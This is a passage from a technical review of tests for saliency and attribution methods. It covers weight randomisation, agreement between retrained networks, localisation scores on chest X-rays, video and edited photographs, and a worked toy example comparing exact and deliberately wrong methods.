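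In *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025), the models predict what a car will do next from the positions and movements of the objects around it. Spieker and colleagues trained 100 models built from decision trees and selected 32 neural networks of similar performance. They ranked the features for each model with SHAP, which averages how much a feature changes the output when added to different combinations of the others. They measured agreement among all the rankings at once with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every model gives the same ranking. $W$ averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks.

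For $m$ models, $W$ converts into the average rank correlation between pairs of models:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

$W$ was 0.31 for the tree models and only 0.04 for the networks, so two equally good networks ranked the features almost independently. When Spieker and colleagues looked only at correct predictions, $W$ rose to 0.40 for the tree models and 0.14 for the networks. That fits Fel and colleagues' premise that models agree more when they are right, but the agreement is still far from ideal by MeGe's standard. However, the networks agreed strongly on the most important feature, which may be all that some users need.

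The type of model also matters. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that predicted the same class. The rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Models of the same type usually agreed well, but tree models often did not agree well with linear models. A linear model can't represent an effect that depends on a combination of features, such as education mattering more for people with long experience, so it spreads that effect over the separate features.

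These comparisons required the models to predict the same class, but not with the same confidence. SHAP usually explains the score behind the class, so two models with the same answer and different scores ought to have somewhat different maps. Fel and colleagues' design has the same limitation, because two networks count as agreeing if both are right, even if one gives the correct class a probability of 51% and the other 99%.

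### Which part of the training was random

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied image networks, which are closer to what Fel and colleagues tested. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, they trained sets of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training images, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class, they measured how many of the highest-scoring features their attribution maps shared.

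On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, where Apicella and colleagues used a ResNet-20, the differences between the sources were smaller. The results were similar for the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and a method that covers parts of the input. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently.

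Fel and colleagues describe training as a deterministic procedure, so that only the data changes between networks. Changing the starting weights as well might lower the same attribution method's MeGe score. MeGe scores are therefore comparable only if the experimenters varied the same things.

An earlier study tried to settle whether retraining changes the network or merely the map. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with different random numbers and then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a map came from. If its accuracy is $a$, the pair's consistency is

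$$1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

which is 1 if the classifier can only guess. For networks that detect fluid in chest X-rays, consistency averaged 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. For support vector machines, an older kind of model, trained on MNIST digits, it was 0.94. Training a support vector machine leads to practically the same solution every time, so this is a helpful control: when retraining barely changes the model, the maps barely change either.

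This measure is very strict, though. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter at a single pixel, the classifier could tell the two networks' maps apart perfectly, and consistency would be 0 even if the maps looked identical to a person. Watson and colleagues also found that consistency was only weakly related to two measures of explanation quality, and concluded that the problem is in the networks. That conclusion holds only if the maps were faithful, which a weak correlation can't establish.

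### Separating the model from the method

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tests whether networks use different features without relying on attribution methods. It alters a picture of one class until a network's internal activations nearly match those for a picture of another class. The altered picture contains the features that this network uses and leaves out much of what it ignores. For a picture of a fish, for example, two of the networks needed the fins and the texture but not the dark background. If a second network relies on other features, it will not recognise the fish in the altered picture.

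Networks trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their input agreed more on these altered pictures than ordinary networks did, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Comparable ordinary networks therefore seem to differ in the features they use. A 1-Lipschitz network also resists small changes, so part of its high ReCo may reflect a real similarity between the retrained networks. This support is indirect because Klabunde and colleagues did not test 1-Lipschitz networks.

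Their results also count against the premise of ReCo. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the more resistant networks agreed less often in their predictions, even though their internal activations were more alike. The differences arose mainly in the last layer, which turns the activations into a class. So two networks can extract much the same evidence and still give different answers, and similar maps would then be correct.

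Some of the disagreement comes from the attribution method itself. RISE and SmoothGrad use random numbers, so they give slightly different maps when run twice on the same network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources of disagreement by retraining the model with SHAP's random numbers fixed, then varying those numbers with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, while SHAP's randomness caused more on two larger ones. The same control would improve Fel and colleagues' test. The distance between two RISE maps of one network would show how much of the distance between maps of different networks is due to RISE's random masks. This control would not detect a method that is consistently wrong.

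Methods that depend little on the network have the opposite advantage. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used SSIM to compare maps from separately trained networks. Only four methods exceeded its baseline of 0.5, and two of them were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps had barely changed in the 2018 weight-randomisation tests. The paper notes that explanations need not be the same across models, but still describes some agreement as an ideal trait.

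Averaging across images can make results more stable, even if the individual maps disagree. Achara and colleagues repeated their search for shortcuts with networks trained from different random seeds. Each network's ranking of regions combined all the test images, and the correlations between the networks' rankings changed little from one training run to the next. A conclusion about which regions a type of network tends to use may therefore hold after retraining, even when the map of a single patient's scan changes.

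## Scoring maps against a marked region, and a study that ran both kinds of test

Most of the tests so far compare maps from two or more networks. A localisation test needs only one network, so it is easy to run on any dataset with outlines or boxes around objects. Ding and Koehn apply the same idea to text, using cue and attractor nouns.

### How to score a map

The pointing game checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked region $R$. Over $N$ images, the result is the share of hits:

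$$\mathrm{Pointing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_i e_i(x_n)\in R_n\big]$$

A single pixel decides each hit, so the pointing game ignores the rest of the map. Relevance mass uses all of it, by measuring what share of the positive attribution falls inside the region. If $e_i^+$ is a pixel's score with negative values set to zero, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, then

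$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,e_i^+}{\sum_i e_i^+}$$

Average precision depends only on the order of the pixels. The experimenter goes down the ranking from the highest score and, at each pixel inside the region, records what share of the pixels so far were inside it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. It is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, and some studies report that area instead.

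Suppose a picture has ten pixels and the object covers the first four.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the object | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Score | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The map fails the pointing game because the highest-scoring pixel, pixel 5, is outside the object. Its relevance mass is 8/12, or 0.67. The object's pixels rank second to fifth, so the average precision is the mean of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which is 0.68. A map with the same score everywhere would have a relevance mass of 0.4, the object's share of the picture.

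The measures also differ in how much of the object a map must cover to score well. If a network recognises dogs by their heads, an accurate map highlights only the head. In a picture where the dog fills a tenth of the frame and its head is a tenth of the dog, this map scores a hit in the pointing game and has a perfect mass of 1. Its average precision is only about 0.19, because the rest of the dog ranks no higher than the background.

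The grid version needs no outlines. The experimenter arranges several pictures of different classes into one image, usually two by two, and uses the attribution method to explain one of the classes. The method's score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the tile showing that class. If the four tiles receive totals of 6, 1, 1 and 2 and the first is the target, the score is 0.6. Spreading the attribution evenly would give 0.25.

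### When the marked region is the wrong answer

All these scores rest on the assumption that the network relies on what is inside the region. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, misses the boat and gets a relevance mass of zero. Similarly, every faithful map of Yang and Kim's scene network, which did not need the objects, would fail a localisation test that treats the object as the correct region.

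A map can also score well without containing any information about the classifier. Suppose someone runs a separate, very accurate object detector and presents its output as an explanation of the boat classifier. This map covers the boat exactly and gets full marks, but it would get the same marks if the classifier's weights were random.

Simple controls show how high a method could score without using the network. One control is a blob in the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put their subject, and another is the output of an edge detector.

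### Tiles that cannot affect the output

Tiling pictures helps because no tile is part of another tile's natural background. The experimenter also picks only pictures that the network classifies with high confidence, at least 0.99 in the work described below, so each tile should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. However, a tile can still contain evidence for another tile's class. An ordinary network pools the results from all positions in the grid into one score per class, so if two tiles show different breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the score of the other breed. A faithful map should then highlight both tiles.

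In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele solved this problem by rewiring the network. Their setting, DiFull, passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own copy of the classifying layers. The score being explained then depends on only one tile, so any attribution to the other tiles must be wrong. They also put a second picture of the target class in the opposite corner. A method that highlights everything typical of the class, whether or not the network uses it, will highlight that corner too.

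They computed 2,000 maps per method, first on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the work to larger networks and to LRP, and found the same patterns. They present the scores as charts, so the table describes them in words. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls.

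| Method, at its usual layer | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | poor | near perfect |
| LRP, with a well-chosen rule | good | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | good | clearly worse, highlights both pictures of the class |
| Occlusion | good for about half the images | near perfect |
| RISE | poor | poor |

Grad-CAM fails because it uses one averaged weight per pattern for the whole picture. In DiFull the gradient is zero outside the target tile, but the averaging discards that information. If the two pictures of the class activate the same patterns equally, each gets half the attribution. Layer-CAM, a variant that weights each position by its own gradient, does not have this problem.

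This matters less in the ResNets, where the last convolutional layer feeds directly into an average over all positions. Every position therefore has the same gradient, and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients. The fault can appear in networks that treat positions differently, as VGG networks can. Rao and colleagues also mention models that learn to rely on one fixed part of the picture.

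RISE fails because of its random masks. A mask that leaves the target tile visible also leaves parts of other tiles visible, so those parts receive some of the attribution. With only 1,000 masks, this error does not average out.

The gradient methods pass DiFull almost automatically because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, so any score calculated by multiplying that gradient is also zero. Guided Backpropagation passes for the same reason, even though its maps barely changed in the 2018 weight-randomisation tests. Rao and colleagues call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, since the test does not assess the attributions inside the target tile. A method could get a perfect score by filling that tile with random numbers and leaving the others blank.

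LRP's near-perfect score depends on how the network is built and how LRP is configured. Rao and colleagues built a network with the same outputs by adding two neurons that each sum the activations of the disconnected tiles. The class score adds one sum and subtracts the other, so they cancel. But the LRP rule in question passes relevance only to positive contributions. If the target tile contributes 2 and the extra neurons contribute 50 and −50, the total is still 2, but 50/52 of the relevance, or 96%, goes to tiles that can't change the output. On the ordinary grid, LRP's result also depends on a parameter, $\gamma$, that sets how strongly it favours positive contributions. The maps localised poorly for values up to 0.01 and well for larger ones.

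DiFull's wiring is artificial, so Rao and colleagues also tested DiPart, which keeps the separate classifiers but lets neighbouring tiles overlap slightly in the convolutional layers. The results were much the same.

### Why smoothing raises the score

The gradient methods did badly on the ordinary grid and almost perfectly on DiFull, partly because the grid score ignores negative attributions. Suppose the target tile contains scores of 5 and −2, and each of the other three tiles contains 4 and −4. The target's share of the positive attribution is 5/17, or 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. But the scores within each of the other tiles cancel out, so only the target tile makes a net contribution.

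Blurring a map lets neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel before the experimenter discards the negative ones. Rao and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps of VGG-19 scored higher than Grad-CAM when the blur was wide enough. The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG-19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. Blurring gradient times input did not help on networks with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that this step, which recentres the signals between layers, scrambles the signs of the contributions.

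Blurring uses no new information about the network, so a large part of the gap between methods on the ordinary grid comes from how they present their scores. Another part comes from the layer at which each method is applied, since Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network from the final convolutional layer to the output. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to that layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. A localisation ranking that compares methods at different layers therefore gives Grad-CAM an easier task.

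### Eight methods on chest X-rays

DiFull controls what the network can use, which isn't possible when testing how well a method works on an existing medical classifier. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) evaluated eight methods using a localisation test, weight randomisation and two comparisons between trained networks.

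The study used two public collections of chest X-rays. The first has 10,675 images, some of which show a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Its test set includes 246 cases with an exact outline of the air. The second has 14,863 images, and its test set includes 601 cases of pneumonia with boxes around the affected areas. For each disease, the researchers trained an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121, another large image network, to detect it. The area under the ROC curve was 0.889 and 0.909 for pneumothorax, and 0.936 and 0.927 for pneumonia.

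The eight methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides the picture into small regions, ranks them by their Integrated Gradients scores and joins the highest-ranked ones.

### A mask that never sees the patient

Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve. Their low baseline was the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient and does not depend on the network. Their high baseline was a network trained to find the abnormality, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

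| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask on both diseases. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average mask, and the other four methods did worse. All seven did worse than the average mask on pneumonia. The scores for the two diseases are not comparable, because pneumonia was marked with boxes, which are larger and simpler in shape than the outlines used for pneumothorax and so easier for a map to overlap.

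This does not prove that the seven methods were unfaithful, because a faithful map would also get a low score if the network used clues outside the outline. Arun and colleagues point out that doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, which is a strong clue for a classifier and lies mostly outside the outline. Low lung volumes and signs of a portable X-ray machine suggest that the patient is in hospital, which could be a clue to pneumonia.

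The result is more decisive about using saliency maps to show where an abnormality is, as clinical studies had done. For that purpose, the marked region is the right answer whatever the network relies on. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate abnormalities instead, and their figures support this, since the U-Net and the RetinaNet scored higher than every saliency method.

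The study also scored maps from networks with random weights, a useful control that combines the two kinds of test. On pneumonia, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation found the boxes about as well with a random network as with a trained one, and SmoothGrad and the smoothed Integrated Gradients found them better with the random network. Any success these four methods had in locating pneumonia therefore did not come from what the network had learned. For the gradient, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, training made a significant difference on both diseases.

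### The same maps under weight randomisation

For the weight-randomisation test, Arun and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 from the top layer down and used SSIM to compare the maps before and after. Each method's threshold was the average SSIM between its maps for 50 random pairs of images. A method passes if randomising all the weights changes its map more than switching to a different patient does.

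| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM, threshold | Pneumonia: SSIM, threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250, 0.239 | 0.173, 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565, 0.314 | 0.253, 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306, 0.239 | 0.230, 0.212 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567, 0.501 | 0.324, 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430, 0.435 | 0.369, 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.814, 0.631 | 0.723, 0.646 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355, 0.359 | 0.234, 0.299 |
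| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409, 0.627 | 0.494, 0.564 |

Five methods fail on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Some of the margins are very small. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passes by 0.005 and Guided Backpropagation by 0.004, while the gradient fails by 0.011.

The separate thresholds also allow one method to pass with a higher SSIM than another that fails. On pneumothorax, the gradient fails with an SSIM of 0.250, while Guided Grad-CAM passes with 0.409. The threshold is easier to meet for methods whose maps depend less on the patient, and Guided Grad-CAM's maps of different patients are more alike than the gradient's.

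Guided Backpropagation passes on both diseases, the reverse of the 2018 result. Arun and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, which may explain some of the difference. Despite the pass, they count it as a limitation that the method's maps dropped below the threshold only when the randomisation reached the last layer.

XRAI fails both times by a wide margin, although it was the best method at localisation. It does depend on the network, since it located the abnormalities significantly better with trained networks than with random ones. It probably fails because it takes the borders of its regions from the X-ray itself. Two maps of the same X-ray therefore share those borders whatever the weights are, while maps of different patients don't, so the threshold is especially hard for XRAI to meet.

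SmoothGrad showed the opposite combination for pneumonia. Its maps changed enough to pass the weight-randomisation test, but they located the disease better after randomisation than before.

### Retrained networks and different architectures

Arun and colleagues then tested what they call repeatability by comparing maps from two separately trained copies of Inception v3, and what they call reproducibility by comparing maps from Inception v3 with maps from DenseNet-121. XRAI had the highest SSIM in all four comparisons.

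| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Inception v3: XRAI | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Two copies of Inception v3: lowest (SmoothGrad) | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Inception v3 and DenseNet-121: XRAI | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Inception v3 and DenseNet-121: lowest | 0.169 (gradient) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
| Two copies of the locating network | 0.976 | 0.802 |

The comparison with the locating networks is not quite fair. A U-Net's output is close to zero over most of the picture, and SSIM is 1 wherever both maps are blank, so two U-Nets' maps would score high even if they marked different regions as abnormal. The other baseline, an SSIM of 0.5, is simply the midpoint of the scale.

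XRAI's results on pneumothorax show why agreement between networks is poor evidence of faithfulness. By SSIM, its map of a trained network was more similar to its map of a random network (0.814) than to its map of another network trained on the same task (0.643). On pneumonia, the maps of the two trained networks were more similar (0.836) than those of a trained and a random network (0.723).

The next table shows whether each method passed each test, with the result for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. A method passes localisation if it scores higher than the average mask, and passes the last two tests if its SSIM is above 0.5.

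| Method | Localisation | Weight randomisation | Retrained network | Other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Integrated Gradients | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
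| Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| XRAI | pass, pass | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |

No method passes all four tests on either disease, and none passes both localisation and weight randomisation. XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM come closest. XRAI passes localisation but fails weight randomisation, and Guided Grad-CAM does the reverse. A hospital that had run only one of these two tests would have chosen XRAI or ruled it out depending on which test it ran.

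The tests are designed in ways that partly favour opposite kinds of map. Coarse, smooth maps tend to overlap well with a large region and to agree between networks, but their smoothness also makes them look similar before and after randomisation. Noisy maps tend to do the reverse. SSIM and the precision-recall curve are both sensitive to how smooth or noisy a map is, so some of the pattern in the table would appear even if all eight methods were equally faithful.

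### Video models and a blob in the centre

In *READ* (October 2026), Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues published similar comparisons for video. They studied VideoMamba, a classifier that cuts each frame into patches and processes them one after another, updating a running memory. Their method, also called READ, calculates how much each patch contributed to the memory at the point where the classifier uses it. They compared it with Layer-CAM, Integrated Gradients and MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this kind of model.

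The study included two controls that ignore both the video and the model. One is a blob in the centre of the frame and the other is a fixed map of random numbers. The table shows results for 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects. Overlap is the area shared by the top quarter of the map and the boxes, divided by the total area they cover together. The last two columns are correlations, so lower is better. The first compares maps before and after randomising all the weights, and the second compares the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up.

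| Method | Pointing | Overlap | Mass | Random weights | Runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Centre control | 0.70 | 0.32 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random control | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

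The centre control matches Integrated Gradients on pointing and scores higher than Layer-CAM. On overlap it scores higher than both and almost as high as READ. From the localisation columns alone, it could be mistaken for a respectable attribution method. The other two columns show that it is not one, because its map is the same for every model and every class.

The random control scores 1.00 in those columns only because Trędowicz and colleagues use the same random map each time. New random numbers for each map would appear to pass both tests, just as they would pass the shuffled-label test. The problem would then show in the localisation columns, which is a good reason to run both kinds of test. The random control's mass of 0.49 also shows that the boxes cover about half the frame, so even a pointing score of 0.66 is not far above chance.

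The tests rank the four real methods differently. Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlations in both of the last two columns, but also the lowest overlap and mass. The rank correlation between a method's place in the runner-up column and its place at localisation is 0.2 for pointing, −0.4 for overlap and −0.2 for mass. Four methods are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to substitute one kind of test for the other. The methods barely differ in the weight-randomisation column.

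Comparing a clip's most likely class with the runner-up can mislead, because the two may be similar actions with the same object, and faithful maps for them should then look similar. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the runner-up with a random class, MambaLRP's correlation on the same dataset and model fell from 0.70 to −0.09 and READ's fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while Layer-CAM's stayed at 0.70. MambaLRP's maps therefore do depend on the class, and only Layer-CAM's seem largely insensitive to it.

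Trędowicz and colleagues also measured how the prediction changed as they restored or removed patches in each frame, starting with the highest-ranked. On these clips, the methods ranked in the same order as they did for overlap, with MambaLRP first, then READ, Layer-CAM and Integrated Gradients. This suggests that the model makes considerable use of the hands and objects, so localisation scores are more informative here than for a model that relied on the background.

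### Finding the right moment

Localisation can also apply to time. Another collection contains instructional videos in which annotators marked when each step of a task begins and ends. For 300 clips, Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell within the marked step. In the mid-sized model, it did in 53.3% of clips for READ, 47.3% for MambaLRP, 46.0% for Integrated Gradients and 17.7% for Layer-CAM. The random control scored 44.3%, so most of the methods were barely better than chance and Layer-CAM was far worse.

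The centre control, which had done well on the spatial test, scored only 7.3%. Its map is the same in every frame, so all the frames tie for the highest score. If the software breaks ties by taking the first frame, then 7.3% is how often the first frame belongs to the step.

This would also explain Layer-CAM's score. It scored the first frame highest in 71.7% of clips. If it succeeds in 7.3% of those clips and matches the random control's rate of 44.3% in the rest, its expected overall success rate is 17.8%, almost exactly the observed figure.

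Trędowicz and colleagues regard the preference for the first frame as a bias. VideoMamba processes each clip in both directions. In the backward direction, the first frame comes last, just before the classifier uses the memory, so less of its information has faded. They designed READ to correct for this bias by dividing each frame's score by a measure of how much any content at that position could contribute.

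The correction helps READ find the marked step, but it might not make the map more faithful. If the first frame's position really gives it more influence, a faithful map should give it more credit. The evidence is mixed. In tests that restored and removed whole frames, READ scored better than MambaLRP on the instructional videos (0.298 against 0.253), but MambaLRP scored better on the clips of people handling objects (0.184 against 0.154), where it favoured the first frame much more often than READ did.

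### Edited photographs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing images in which the marked region should matter. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues built a detector that tells AI-generated photographs from real ones and tested 18 maps of it, including three controls. For localisation, they used 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area, and they treated the area the tool was supposed to change as the right answer.

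They also ran a deletion test, in which they blurred the highest-ranked regions in order and recorded how far the detector's score fell. The table shows the fall for a selection of maps, relative to a random map. Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. The region ensemble, Kuturin and colleagues' own method, combines three maps over patches of similar pixels.

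| Map | Deletion, gain over random | Average precision | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | 0.183 | 0.205 |
| Centre control | 0.037 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge control | 0.015 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Random control | 0 | 0.170 | 0.075 |

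The edge detector scored higher in the pointing game than every method that produced a usable map for all 200 photographs. The centre control matched the best method in average precision. Neither control did significantly better than random in the deletion test, as expected, because their maps don't depend on the detector being explained.

Kuturin and colleagues say that the deletion results follow none of the localisation rankings, which is true of the exact order but understates the agreement. Across the 14 methods that remain after excluding the controls and RISE, which gave positive scores on only five photographs, the deletion gain has a rank correlation of 0.65 with average precision and 0.73 with pointing. Methods that find the edit also tend to find what moves the detector's score. The controls break this pattern because they find the edit for reasons unconnected with the detector.

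The deletion test is also limited, because its ranking partly reflects how well each method suits the chosen replacement for the deleted regions. Kuturin and colleagues used only blurring, and on an earlier version of their detector, replacing regions with the average colour instead reversed the result for their own region-based methods.

The marked regions did not always match the areas that had been changed. For one of the three editing tools, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the region that the tool was asked to change, compared with about 1% or less for the other two. A map that highlighted those stray changes would correctly show the detector's evidence but still get a lower score.

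The detector also recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake. There is little reason to expect a faithful map to highlight the edit in the other 125. The earlier version of the detector missed 96 of 100 edited photographs, and no map for that version did measurably better than a random one in the deletion test. Several of the same methods, unchanged, did well once the detector had improved.

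## Five imagined methods under every test

Nobody knows the complete correct map for the networks in the earlier tests. We therefore use an invented example with four pixels and five very simple models, where the correct map for each model is obvious. This lets us try right and wrong attribution methods on every test and see which methods pass.

### The models and the maps

The picture is $x = (3, 1, 2, 1)$. Pixels 1 and 2 show the object, and pixels 3 and 4 show the scene. Each model outputs the value of a single pixel:

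- The object model outputs pixel 1.
- The scene model outputs pixel 3.
- The shuffled-label model outputs pixel 4.
- The student computes the same function as the object model, so it also outputs pixel 1.
- The shortcut model learned from object labels but outputs pixel 3, because the scene gave away the object in its training pictures.

The exact method is gradient times input, which assigns the whole output to the one pixel that matters and zero to the rest. For the object model, the map is (3, 0, 0, 0). The plain gradient gives the same maps after rescaling, so using it instead would make no difference here.

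The other four methods are wrong. One returns a copy of the input, one returns a fixed mask over the object, and one returns fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The last computes the exact map and then swaps the two pixels within each region, so pixel 2 gets pixel 1's credit. The table shows each map divided by its maximum.

| Method | Object model, student | Scene model, shortcut model | Shuffled-label model |
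|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Copy of the input | (1, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓) | (1, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓) | (1, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓) |
| Fixed mask | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Noise | random | random | random |
| Swapped | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The next table gives the test results. The first two columns are Pearson correlations with the object model's map. The correlation should be low in the shuffled-label test and high in the consistency test. The contrast column is the MCS for the object region, and the last two columns show whether the highest-scoring pixel is on the object.

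| Method | Shuffled labels | Student | Contrast | Pointing, object model | Pointing, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −⅓ | 1 | 0.5 | hit | miss |
| Copy of the input | 1 | 1 | 0 | hit | hit |
| Fixed mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | hit | hit |
| Noise | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 on average | hits half the time | hits half the time |
| Swapped | −⅓ | 1 | 0.5 | hit | miss |

For the first entry, both exact maps have a mean of ¼. The products of their deviations from the mean add up to −¼, and the squared deviations add up to ¾ in each map, so the correlation is −¼ ÷ ¾ = −⅓. For the contrast score, the object's average is ½ in the object model and 0 in the scene model.

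### Tests that expect a change

The copy and the mask correctly fail the shuffled-label test because they stay the same whatever the model does, like the edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues compared with saliency maps. Noise passes, with an average correlation of 0, compared with −⅓ for the exact method.

Noise also produces this result more reliably on larger pictures, because the standard deviation of its correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ pixels. That is 0.58 for four pixels and less than 0.005 for a 224 by 224 photograph.

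Weight randomisation has the same weakness, and it can also make the exact method look bad. Suppose the experimenter replaces the object model's four weights with random ones, each either 1 or −1. The exact map becomes (±3, ±1, ±2, ±1). Its correlation with the original map averages zero if the scores keep their signs. With absolute values, the new map is always (3, 1, 2, 1), and the correlation is 0.87. The exact method then seems insensitive to the weights, although it describes both models correctly. The randomised model uses every pixel, and the brightest pixel contributes most.

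A correlation above zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what correlation the correct maps would have. *Signal or noise?* randomised a network that detects an irregular heartbeat from electrical recordings of the heart. For most methods, the correlation with the original maps fell to nearly zero. It stayed somewhat higher for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, even after complete randomisation. This could mean that these maps depend only partly on the weights, or that the random network still responds to some of the same peaks in the recording.

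One way to detect noise is to measure how well a method's maps agree when they should. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* compares each correlation after randomisation with two reference values. The upper value is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 final layers, and the lower is the agreement with the map of a different picture of the same class. If the correlation stays near the upper value after randomisation, the map isn't responding to the model. Noise would have an upper value of about zero, which would show that there was no agreement for randomisation to destroy.

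### Tests that expect agreement

The student test rejects only noise. The copy and the mask get a correlation of 1 because they give every model the same map. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, if equal predictions are assumed to mean equal reasoning, a proof of faithfulness would require every possible model that perfectly mimics the original to receive the same explanation. The fixed mask meets this condition even though it doesn't depend on any model. It fails only if models with different predictions must also receive different explanations.

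The exact method passes because the student computes the same function as its teacher, which a real student might not do. Suppose pixel 1 was always three times as bright as pixel 2 in the training pictures, and the student outputs three times pixel 2. Its output here is 3, the same as the teacher's, but its correct map is (0, 1, 0, 0) after rescaling. The exact method now has a correlation of −⅓ and fails, while the mask still scores 1.

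The copy and the mask also hit the object in the object model, so combining a consistency test with a plausibility test, as Ding and Koehn recommend, doesn't rule out methods that ignore the model.

Ding and Koehn reverse the criterion when the model's prediction is wrong, which partly guards against maps that ignore the model. Their control, which always favours the nearest noun, would pass on 14% of the Syneval sentences under the ordinary criterion and 86% under the reversed one. These figures add up to 100% because a map that ignores the model can meet only one of the two criteria for a given sentence. Such a map can still score well if, on most sentences, the model's prediction happens to select the criterion that the map meets.

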